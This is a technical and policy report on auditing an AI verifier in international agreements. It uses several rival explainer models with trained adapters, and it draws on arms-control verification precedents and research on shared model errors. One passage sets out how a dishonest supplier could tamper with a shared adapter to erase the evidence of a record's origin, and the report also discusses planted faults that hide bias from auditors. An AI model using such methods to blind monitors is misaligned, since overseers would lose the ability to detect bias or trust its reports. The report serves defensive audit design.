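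An explainer with billions of parameters is a black box under the Los Alamos rule, even to the people who trained it. A jointly certified explainer would therefore require rivals to trust something far more complicated than the small computers they failed to agree on. Unlike warhead inspectors, each state could take a copy home and test it millions of times without handling plutonium. That would catch more accidental faults but could still miss a deliberate one. The warhead precedent is a strong reason not to rely on a single certified explainer.

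Cankaya responds to the failure by having rival machines check one another when they judge records, as they do when they compute hashes. The design uses at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party, and no verdict leaves the data centre unless the clusters agree. Separate explainers extend this idea from computers to models, but they could leak more secret information. A "pass" or "fail" result can carry very little, whereas a great deal could be hidden in an explainer's prose about confidential records.

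### One data centre and many national judgments

The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, combines a shared international service with separate national analysis. It has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway, with 307 of a planned 337 facilities certified by February 2026. The facilities monitor vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases.

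The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the centre in Vienna that receives these measurements. The centre sends member states both the raw data and its own analysis, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. It issues automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after an event, and a bulletin reviewed by human analysts within two days. Many states have a national data centre, often an earthquake institute, that examines the same data for its own government.

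The treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023) leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states and lets them use the Vienna centre for their own analysis. A state can have the centre apply that state's own criteria for picking out suspicious events, and can supply software for the centre to install and run. It can also ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event. The result counts as the requesting state's product, though every other state may see it. For on-site inspections, the protocol instead keeps nationals of both the accusing and the accused state off the team.

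A similar system for AI would combine two of the arrangements. An international body would save the verifier's activations, run a standard explainer on them and give every party the report. Any party could also run its own explainer on the same activations and reach its own conclusion. C would at least have the standard report, and B would not have to accept it.

A dispute in 2026 showed how such a system handles weak evidence. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 6 February a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (JIIA, 2026), a commentary from a Japanese policy institute, reports that the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and that later analysis had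 not changed this finding. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify explosions, so the data could not show their cause.

The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR ran its own analysis. It found a wave pattern that can indicate an explosion, but noted that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

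Separate analysis did not settle this dispute, because the signal was too faint for anyone to interpret with confidence. It did give other governments a reason to withhold judgment without relying on Washington's or Beijing's account. An audit of the verifier could also end unresolved. If the auditors saved activations from the wrong layer, a third explainer would not help, just as a third seismological institute would not have helped here. Seismologists also have an advantage over AI auditors, since they can examine the recorded waves themselves and share a well-tested theory of how waves travel through rock.

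### What past agreements show about who inspects

At an event in April 2026, several teams drew lessons for AI from a database of arms control agreements maintained by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) counted 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 31 agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements among more states, they did so under 53% of mechanisms. A body created by the treaty ran another 26%, and an existing outside body ran the remaining 21%.

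The figures show that states have often agreed to inspect one another, including under treaties with many members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, for example, the 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The researchers also found ten clauses that forbid interference with a state's own monitoring equipment, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment, all in agreements between two states. An agreement on AI could likewise forbid the parties to interfere with one another's explainers or to hide information from them.

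A count of mechanisms is weak evidence of how well any of them worked, since it gives an unused arrangement the same weight as one that inspectors used every week. Several mechanisms may also come from the same treaty, so the 61 in two-state agreements may not be independent decisions. Two states have an obvious reason to inspect each other, but mutual inspection in a treaty with a hundred members would require thousands of pairings. States that inspect each other also do not necessarily bring their own instruments. The number of agreements is uncertain too, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33 for what appear to be the same 99 mechanisms.

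The data also give some support for an international body. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions ran only 21% of all mechanisms but carried out nine of the thirteen challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. Thirteen is a small sample, but B's complaint about the verifier is much more like a challenge inspection than a routine visit.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored agreements out of 100 for the strength of their verification, using weights that they chose themselves and that readers can change. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow, the 1987 missile treaty and two later ones on long-range nuclear weapons, scored between 54 and 59, among the highest. They attribute these scores to the two powers having equal incentive and capability to demand rigorous checks from each other. A and B may be matched in this way, but C is not.

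### What a party gains from its own check

The political argument for separate explainers starts from the fact that governments decide how much doubt to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year on its territory and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not results from seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. Similarly, a shared explainer could be accurate enough for every engineer involved and still fail to persuade one of the governments.

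If B's own developers built the explainer, B's officials know who chose the training data and who could have tampered with it. They can question those people, repeat the training run and try other settings. They don't have this knowledge or these checks for an explainer made in A, however well it scores, so they have good reason to rely more on their own.

The parties also have to defend the audit's result at home. Daley describes how opponents of a test ban used real technical uncertainty to argue that no agreement could ever be verified. If the audit clears the verifier, B's government will face critics who say that A's engineers wrote the report. It can answer that B's own engineers looked for bias with B's tools and found none, which it couldn't say if they had used a foreign explainer, even an accurate one.

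A party's own explainer may also reveal a defect aimed at that party alone. Suppose A's developer has trained a shared explainer to omit a record's origin when the omission helps A. A has no reason to look for the defect, and C may not know what to look for. B has a reason to look, but the shared explainer would hide the evidence. An explainer built in B would not have the same defect unless A had tampered with its training or B had started from A's model. B can also train its explainer specifically to notice origin, which matters more to B than to anyone else. Catching such defects is the only one of the three advantages that could make the audit more accurate as well as easier to accept.

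### Objections

A state may be persuaded by its own check even when the check is inaccurate. B's officials might trust their own explainer because it is theirs and test it less strictly than they would test A's. If it then misses the bias, B will confidently defend a false result. A government's confidence should therefore not count as evidence about the verifier, and the parties should test every explainer on cases with known answers before anyone relies on it. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on the threats to test for, having other teams repeat the work and publishing the range of uncertainty. For the test-ban treaty, a Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later became part of its monitoring system, but AI changes too fast for the parties to take that long.

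B might also invent a fault, or A might find a real one and say nothing. Separate explainers do not prevent either, but they make silence less useful, because B has reason to look for any fault that harms it and can report one that A leaves out. An invented fault is easier to expose when everyone has the same activations and can repeat the test that supposedly revealed it. Outside experts could check the accusation over the Chinese test in a similar way, by looking for a signal at the stated place and time. Separate explainers offer less protection when A and B want the same thing. For example, both might prefer a verifier that overlooks their influence campaigns in C, and C would then need an explainer that neither of them controls.

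In practice, C may only be able to use its right to bring its own explainer by borrowing an ally's. If C used a model from B, the audit would seem to include three independent reports, although two of them would depend on B's developers. C's officials might not know which of B's choices affected their result. An agreement could at least require each party to declare where its explainer came from, so that nobody mistakes related reports for independent ones.

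In the test-ban system, the Vienna centre gives weaker states a software package called "NDC in a box" (NDC stands for national data centre), trains their staff and helps with installation. In its annual report for 2025, the CTBTO (2026) describes an initiative to ensure that every signatory can access and analyse the data. Small states also pool their experts, as the national data centres of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to do in 2019, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry. C could likewise join other states without frontier models to build or adapt an explainer that they control together, perhaps from a model whose weights anyone can download.

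This help would leave C less independent in an AI audit than it does under the test-ban treaty. Once C's seismologists have the software and the training, they can judge a wave pattern for themselves. But a packaged explainer would have its developer's choices built in, and C's staff could not easily see them.

C could instead borrow an explainer from each rival, A and B, and run both in its own facility, on records and questions that neither had seen. A defect that A had planted to protect itself would probably not appear in B's explainer. C would learn most when an explainer's output went against the interest of the state that supplied it. If A's explainer indicated that the verifier favoured A, C would have good reason to investigate. Using both explainers would not help C find faults that they shared because of similar training, and C would still need people able to design the tests.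 But it would cost far less than building a frontier model, and C would not have to choose which of the two to trust.

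## Giving a rival's explainer access to the verifier

Suppose B wants to examine the verifier with an explainer built from its own language model. The oracles and autoencoders described so far began as copies of the model they explain, so they could take in its activations directly. B's model cannot, because models trained separately use the positions in an activation for different things. Llama-3.1-8B, from the American company Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, both produce 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, but the seventeenth number in one has no particular connection with the seventeenth in the other. B therefore needs an adapter, a small trained component that converts the verifier's activations into a form its own model can use.

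### How an adapter works

The simplest adapter is a linear projection, which multiplies the activation by a grid of adjustable weights:

v′ = Πv

Here *v* is the verifier's activation, Π is the grid and *v′* is the list of numbers that goes into the explainer. If the verifier's activations have *m* numbers and the explainer's have *n*, the grid has *n* rows and *m* columns, and each number in *v′* is a weighted sum of all the numbers in *v*.

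Developers can set the weights by training the adapter and the explainer together, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did. They started with vectors *v* from layer ℓ of a target model, each with a known description *E*, and adjusted both components to reduce

loss = −average of log p(*E* | Πv, ℓ)

where p is the probability that the explainer assigns to the known description. Developers can also align the adapter beforehand. They run both models on the same ordinary text and adjust Π to bring the converted activations close to the explainer's own:

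average of ‖h_explainer − Πh_target‖

This step needs no descriptions, only text that both models can process.

A projection can lose information. For example, the verifier's activations might have three numbers and those of B's model two. If a record from A produces (0.8, 0.1, 0.9) and the same record from B produces (0.8, 0.1, 0.0), only the third number depends on the origin. If the grid gives that number no weight, both records reach B's explainer as the same pair of numbers, and questioning the explainer cannot recover the difference. Whenever *m* is larger than *n*, at least *m* − *n* independent directions are lost. Even when *m* is not larger than *n*, training may give a direction almost no weight because it rarely mattered in the training text.

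### Whether a model explains itself best

Li and colleagues tested for privileged access, the hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. They trained five models, including a copy of the target, Llama-3.1-8B, to describe the target's features.

The researchers then tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of the training. A judge model rated how well each description matched an existing label from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. They also tested the explainers on full activations, which mix many features and were absent from the training data. Full activations have no labels, so the researchers used the prediction test from feature labelling and scored the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. The table gives both scores out of 100.

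| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Feature descriptions | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter aligned beforehand | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, adapter not aligned beforehand | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter not aligned beforehand | not given | 63.9 | 12.6 |

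Qwen3-8B was only about six points behind the target on single features, but on full activations it scored less than half as much as the target. The change of measure does not explain the larger gap, because the correlation scores on single features were also close, at 40.6 for Qwen and 45.1 for Llama. Two much cruder methods beat Qwen on full activations. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 38.9, and asking an untrained copy of Llama what the activation meant scored 43.3. Qwen's low score is a serious weakness for an audit, because the verifier produces full activations when it processes a record.

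The results for Llama-3.1-70B suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the adapter. This model is almost nine times the size of the target, yet it had the lowest score when its adapter started from random weights. Aligning the adapter beforehand raised its score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, still well below the target's 49.7. The researchers tested Qwen only with a random start, so its score of 21.1 probably understates what it could achieve as an explainer.

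An explainer built from another model also needs more training examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46%. This difference would matter to B if few of the verifier's features had reliable labels.

A close relative of the target model can explain it as well as the target itself can, or better. When the target was Google's Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 on feature descriptions, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

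Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the effect of changing an activation. For example, they ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and asked the explainer how the answer would change. The Qwen explainer's predictions about Qwen were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the Llama explainer's. The Llama explainer was better at predicting changes in Llama, by 48.6% to 41.7%. However, a Qwen explainer trained without the inserted activation still scored 59.9% on Qwen. Most of the original Qwen explainer's success must have come from the text and the question, so its lead over Llama's is weak evidence that a model is better at reading its own activations.

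### Better adapters

Later work shows that a carefully trained adapter can recover much of what Qwen lost. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first trained the adapter on its own, using 469,000 examples, to turn a single activation into a series of artificial words from which a second model could reproduce the original text. They then trained the adapter and the second model together to answer questions about such texts, for example about a person's profession.

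On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an explainer built from the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 on a measure of how close an answer's meaning is to the correct one, and an explainer built from Llama itself scored 0.379. The researchers consider the two approaches largely comparable across the models they tried.

These questions are about the text, and any competent model that has processed the text is likely to represent the answers. But B's model may contain nothing that corresponds to a bias peculiar to the verifier. The test also shows how an explainer can score well without using the activation. When Zhao and colleagues removed the adapter's output, the trained explainer still did fairly well on questions with a limited set of answers, because it had learned what kinds of answers to expect. It did much worse on questions about particular facts. B should run the same check on its own explainer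 before believing anything it reports about A.

A more capable explainer does not always make up for being a different model from the one it explains. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a 27-billion-parameter explainer and a linear adapter to describe features of two smaller models from the same Gemma 3 family. On the paper's largest set of strictly filtered features, the large explainer's descriptions of the one-billion-parameter model agreed with existing labels 17.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for that model's own explainer. For the four-billion-parameter model, the large explainer did worse, with 32.1% agreement compared with 39.4% for the model's own explainer. The large explainer had also trained on twice as many labelled features as the small ones. If this pattern holds more widely, a strong national model would help B most when the verifier is weak, and the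 parties would not want a weak verifier.

### Compatible and incompatible models

The parties could connect each model to a common format instead of building an adapter for every pair of models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) describes such a system, the Universal Activation Bus. Each model has one adapter that converts its activations into lists of 3,072 numbers in a shared space, and another that converts them back. The researchers trained the system with four models and then froze its shared parts, so adding a new model requires training only its own two adapters. About 10,000 matched positions in ordinary text were enough to place OLMo-2-7B's activations accurately in the shared space.

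Some models' activations could not be converted accurately. Before building the system, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B. They then checked whether each converted activation was closer to the Llama activation for the same text than to any other in a set of 4,096. It was at least 98.6% of the time for Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B, Falcon3-3B and OLMo-2-7B, and at most 4.7% of the time for Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B. No candidate fell in between.

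Alibaba's Qwen matched the American reference model, while Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi did not, so compatibility does not follow national lines. B therefore could not assume that either its own model or A's was compatible with the verifier. Even after a failure, another model may still be able to interpret the activations. Zhao and colleagues' explainer worked on Gemma-3-4B, one of the rejected models, with a larger, nonlinear adapter.

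The common format also made it possible to use one model's explainer on another model's activations. Kim and colleagues passed other models' activations through the shared space to the natural language autoencoder that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a simple classifier on the autoencoder's explanations of Qwen's own activations to recognise nine topics and behaviours, such as mathematics, flattery and refusal. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time on explanations of Qwen's activations, between 88.2% and 94.4% on those for the four original models, and 84.9% on those for OLMo, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

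OLMo's average concealed a nearly complete failure on sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative). The classifier recognised only 6% of the texts about sentiment but at least 86% of those in every other category. A simpler test applied directly in the shared space still detected the sentiment, so the information was lost after that point, either in the conversion to Qwen's format or in the autoencoder's wording. An adapter for the verifier could likewise pass a broad test but lose the origin of a record.

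The details also differed between models. When the researchers gave several models the same medical article, the autoencoder's account of Qwen's own activation mentioned a cancer prevention trial, its account of SmolLM2's mentioned prostate-cancer imaging, and its account of OLMo's mentioned a debate about cancer and diet. An auditor could rely on these accounts to learn that the article was about cancer research, but not what the research was.

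### Predicting what a model will do

Studies of behaviour give less support to privileged access. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a change to a prompt would alter their own answers, then ran both prompts to check. Even leading models made simple mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem would not change their answers. When the researchers added it, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

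Zeng and colleagues then trained models to estimate how often a change would alter an answer, and had them make these predictions about one another. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama did. Self-prediction did have an advantage when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

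*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help with this kind of prediction. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one after the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". For thousands of such cases, an AI agent had to judge from the conversation whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Giving the agent an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its judgments. The natural language autoencoder's explanations usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The paper did not compare a model's own explainer with another model's.

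These results differ from the earlier ones partly because an explainer can interpret an activation only if it has learned how the target encodes information, whereas it can often predict behaviour from the text and a general knowledge of language models. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found an own-model advantage on one behavioural task. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained explainers to predict the answer the target would give without it. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama's predictions about Qwen. Llama also predicted its own answers better than Qwen did (63.8% compared with 56.7%).

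A plausible explanation is that Li and colleagues trained on one kind of edit, which let each explainer learn how its particular target reacts to hints. Zeng and colleagues used many kinds of edit, for which a broad sense of what influences language models may be more useful. Neither study tested this explanation. The behavioural results are encouraging for B because they suggest that a capable model of its own could help choose which edited records to try on the verifier, even if the two models are unrelated.

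### Accuracy and independence

If B cared only about accuracy, the results on activations would favour an explainer made from the verifier or a closely related model. But B could then lose much of the independence it wanted. If the supplier had trained the verifier to treat material from A as harmless, an explainer made from a copy would start with the same tendency and might describe the leniency as ordinary judgment. A related model trained on the same text could miss the same accidental faults. These risks are an inference from how developers make these models. Li and colleagues compared average scores, which don't show whether explainers fail on the same cases.

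The trade-off may be less severe than their table suggests. The 0.1% similarity between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B comes from comparing the two lists of numbers directly, so it mostly reflects differences in how the models arrange information. Kim and colleagues' matching test suggests that two related models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, represent much of the same information in arrangements that a linear map can align. An adapter can therefore make an independently trained explainer more accurate without giving it the verifier's training history.

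But a method that aligns an adapter on ordinary text trains it to preserve what the two models have in common. A planted fault would be specific to the verifier, so B's model may contain nothing for the adapter to match it to. B's explainer might then miss the fault because it never receives the relevant information, whereas a copy could receive that information and treat it as normal.

B's explainer might also fill the gap with its own assumptions. Kim and colleagues converted an activation from Llama's middle layers and inserted it into Qwen, whose upper layers then completed a sentence about which AI it was with "Qwen". This is a limited test of how much the receiving model adds, because they replaced the activation of only one token and left the rest of Qwen's processing intact. The result still gives B a reason to check whether a suspicious explanation came from the verifier or from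 B's own model.

### A shared adapter as a common point of failure

For convenience, the parties might agree on one adapter or common format and connect all their explainers to it. A single defect there could mislead every explainer at once. Suppose that *u* is the direction in which the verifier's activations differ between A's records and B's, scaled to length 1. A dishonest supplier could replace the projection Πv with

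v′ = Π(v − (u · v)u)

The expression (u · v)u is the part of the activation that lies along *u*. The altered adapter removes that part and converts the rest normally. Since it removes only one direction out of several thousand, scores on a broad test would probably change very little. But A's, B's and C's explainers would all lose this evidence of where the record came from, and their reports could agree just because all three lack it.

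Shared training labels can also lead different explainers to make the same error. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero and attributed about 44% of these failures to poor labels in Neuronpedia. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its label refers to technical computing terms. If all three states trained their explainers on that label, all three explainers could repeat the error.

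The simplest protection is to give each party the verifier's original activations and let it train its own adapter on text it chooses. The parties could still agree on a file format for the activations. They could also use a common adapter as an additional check, as long as they did not count reports made with it as independent. Three separately trained adapters may still all miss the same direction if they were aligned on similar text, but no single supplier could hide information from all the explainers.

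### What each level of access reveals

Each party would need some access to the verifier, and more access exposes more secrets. The inspected state wants to protect its records, the supplier wants to protect its model, and each auditing party wants to protect its explainer and keep its suspicions private. Three arrangements distribute these risks differently among them.

| Access | What a party can do | What it reveals, and to whom |
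|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Run, alter and study the verifier at home | The whole model, permanently, to every party that receives a copy |
| Activations in a sealed facility | Run its own explainer on records inside and take out agreed answers | Some of the verifier's workings to the party; possibly the party's explainer to whoever controls the building |
| Questions only | Submit records and compare the verdicts | Verdicts to the party; the party's suspicions to whoever runs the verifier |

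Giving each party the full weights allows the most thorough audit. B could save activations from any layer, train several explainers and edit the activations to test the explainers' claims, without telling anyone what it was looking for. But A could use its copy to search privately for wording that gets an influence campaign past the verifier. The supplier could not take the weights back, and a verifier whose weaknesses every state has studied may soon need replacing.

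If B can only ask the verifier questions, the weights stay secret, and B can still learn a good deal by swapping the details that identify A and B in a record. The operator would see which details B changed, though B could hide the important tests among many routine ones. A could also use unlimited questions to look for weaknesses in the verifier, so the agreement would have to cap the number. B would need proof, such as a matching hash of the model file, that the system answering its questions was the one that judges real records.

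Repeated questions may still miss a planted fault that depends on an unusual combination of conditions. Karvonen and colleagues point out that tools for reading activations did help in earlier exercises where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular behaviour. A planted fault is more like those hidden behaviours than the naturally occurring ones on which the tools did not help. This is a reason to give the parties access to activations, along with the right to run edited records so that they can test the explainers' suggestions.

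Sending the activations of real records to each capital would defeat the purpose of sealing the facility. The first stage of Zhao and colleagues' training teaches an adapter to recover text from an activation, and a state could use the same method to recover confidential records. Activations therefore need the same protection as the records that produced them.

B could nevertheless prepare most of its adapter at home, because Zhao and colleagues trained theirs from saved activations without keeping the target model in memory. The opercould run the verifier on public text chosen by B and send B the activations. B would learn something about the verifier, but it would not need the weights or see any customer's data. For an explainer with four billion parameters, one pass through the training data took about 14 chip-hours across the two stages. B would need a separate adapter for each layer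 it wanted to examine.

An adapter trained on public text may work less well on data-centre records. Kim and colleagues' system matched activations to their exact counterparts at least 99.6% of the time when the text resembled the training material. For texts from other sources, it did so about 61% to 79% of the time, partly because many of those texts closely resembled one another. B should therefore include invented records in the real format, with fictitious customers from both countries, and test whether the adapter preserves the difference between them.

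### Adapting a sealed environment built for screening

The parties could start with Cankaya's sealed environment, in which separate computer clusters trusted by the inspected state, the inspecting state and a third party must agree before an answer leaves. Cankaya designed it to screen workloads, and an audit with explainers would need different rules about what may leave. A "pass" or "fail" carries one bit of information. A text of 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to about 1,660 bits, enough to hide a customer's name and address in a harmless-looking sentence. The parties could instead make the explainers answer a fixed questionnaire. The answers to twenty questions with four options each would carry at most 40 bits. The full explanations could stay inside for inspectors to consult in a dispute, under rules both sides had accepted.

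The parties would also have to change the requirement that the clusters agree. In screening, it prevents one side's computer from releasing a false verdict or a secret on its own. If the parties applied it to explainers, A could suppress B's finding of bias by having its own explainer report none. Each explainer's answers should therefore leave separately, after the guards check that they are in the agreed form. The parties would need another procedure to decide whether a difference between the answers came from the verifier, an adapter or an explainer.

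Agreement between the clusters would still be useful at an earlier step. The parties could run the verifier on the same record on each cluster and compare the activations before any explainer received them. This would reveal whether someone had given B's explainer altered numbers. Comparing hashes might not work, because chips of different designs can round numbers slightly differently. The parties would have to use arithmetic that gives identical results on every cluster, or agree on how large a difference to accept.

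The environment would also have more secrets to protect. In the screening design these are mainly the inspected state's records, but in the audit each cluster would also hold the verifier's weights and one party's explainer. If the audit took place in A, B's explainer would run in A's building on a machine that B trusted. A might learn from the explainer which faults B had trained it to notice. Both parties would want the machine's memory wiped, A to protect its records and B to protect its explainer. Each party could keep a copy of its explainer and adapter at home and give the other parties hashes of both before the audit, so that it could later show which versions it had used.

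## Testing whether the explainers fail together

Wiping memory and comparing hashes can stop one party from tampering with another's explainer, but they can't stop three honest explainers from missing the same fault. To find out how likely this is, the parties would have to test the explainers on cases with known answers and compare their mistakes. Nearly all existing evidence on shared mistakes comes from ordinary language models answering questions, not from explainers reading activations. It is still relevant because an explainer starts as a language model and probably keeps many of that model's tendencies and gaps.

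### Measuring shared errors

Suppose testers give A's and B's explainers ten cases in which the testers know what decided the verifier's verdict. For each case, the explainers have to choose whether the deciding factor was the record's wording, length, format or origin. Each explainer gets six cases right.

| Cases | A's explainer | B's explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Correct | Correct |
| 6 | Correct | Wrong |
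| 7 | Wrong | Correct |
| 8 and 9 | Wrong | Wrong, same answer as A's |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong, different answer from A's |

Counting how often the explainers agree would be misleading, because good models agree whenever they are both right. If two models err independently and each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on about 81% of questions.

One solution is to measure how often the two explainers give the same wrong answer when both err. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. In the table, both explainers err in three cases and give the same answer in two of them, so the rate is 67%. Two explainers choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give the same one a third of the time. The measure does not reflect how often both err, so a pair that erred together only once in a thousand cases would score 100% if they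 gave the same answer in that case.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the cases and subtract the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The explainers give identical answers in seven cases out of ten, so observed agreement is 0.70. By chance, both would be right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases. Both would be wrong in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of cases and would pick the same wrong answer in a third of those, which adds 0.053. Chance agreement is therefore 0.413, and

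κ = (0.70 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) ≈ 0.49

A score of 0 means the two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model gives the first of two options 51% and the other gives it 49%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are almost identical, and the full version takes this into account.

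Several later studies use a simpler error correlation, which records only whether each answer is right or wrong. In the table, both explainers err in 0.30 of cases, compared with 0.16 by chance, and the correlation is

(0.30 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.58

This is higher than κ because it counts case 10 as a shared failure even though the answers differ. Both ways of counting are useful in an audit. If the verifier's real fault is that it favours A's records, an explainer that cites the wording and one that cites the length are both wrong. But their disagreement would at least prompt someone to investigate, whereas two identical wrong answers would look like confirmation.

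### More capable models share more errors

Goel and colleagues analysed 130 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, using two sets of multiple-choice questions covering many subjects and reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity to others in its group. They compared only models from different developers, so that two versions of one company's model would not inflate the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, even after the correction for chance. The trend also held within individual subjects and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly.

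Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same trend in a larger collection. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Almost every pair of models on both leaderboards exceeded the random rate.

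Kim, Garg and colleagues then estimated how much different factors contribute to the rate. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a rate about 5 points higher. On the Helm data, sharing a developer added 2.2 points, while the same difference in accuracy added about 13.5. Choosing models from different developers therefore lowered the rate on both leaderboards, but on Helm it could not offset the effect of choosing highly accurate models.

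Some of this agreement may come from the test rather than from anything the models have in common. A multiple-choice question often has one wrong answer that is nearly right, and capable models may choose it for good reasons. The answer format can also matter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their answers, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended mainly on one small model. Testers could guard against letter preferences by shuffling the options separately for each explainer.

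The leaderboard models are now old, but newer models still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used models as judges to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three American developers, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation among leading models hardly changed after correcting for question difficulty, but difficulty was measured using smaller models, and the same questions may not be hard for large models.

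The errors of leading models and small, openly available ones had a correlation of only 0.07. This is partly because the leading models erred about 11% of the time and the small ones about 34%. With rates that different, the correlation could not exceed about 0.49, even if the leading models erred only where the small ones did. But 0.07 is far below that limit, so a weaker explainer from C might catch some faults that two advanced ones from A and B both miss, though it would also make more mistakes of its own.

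Another concern is that an explainer copied from the verifier would excuse the verifier's leniency. A study by Goel and colleagues lends this some support. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found, after controlling for accuracy, that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

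### Forecasts and the outcome they share

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events whose outcomes were already known, and asked each model for the probability that the event would happen. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after he removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work as a single forecaster with some added noise.

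The definition of error makes that conclusion too strong. When an event happens, every forecast below 1 is too low, and when it does not, every forecast above 0 is too high. The errors therefore move together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. If two people each write down a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the events happen, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and the variance of each person's forecasts is about 0.083. The correlation between their errors is

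0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

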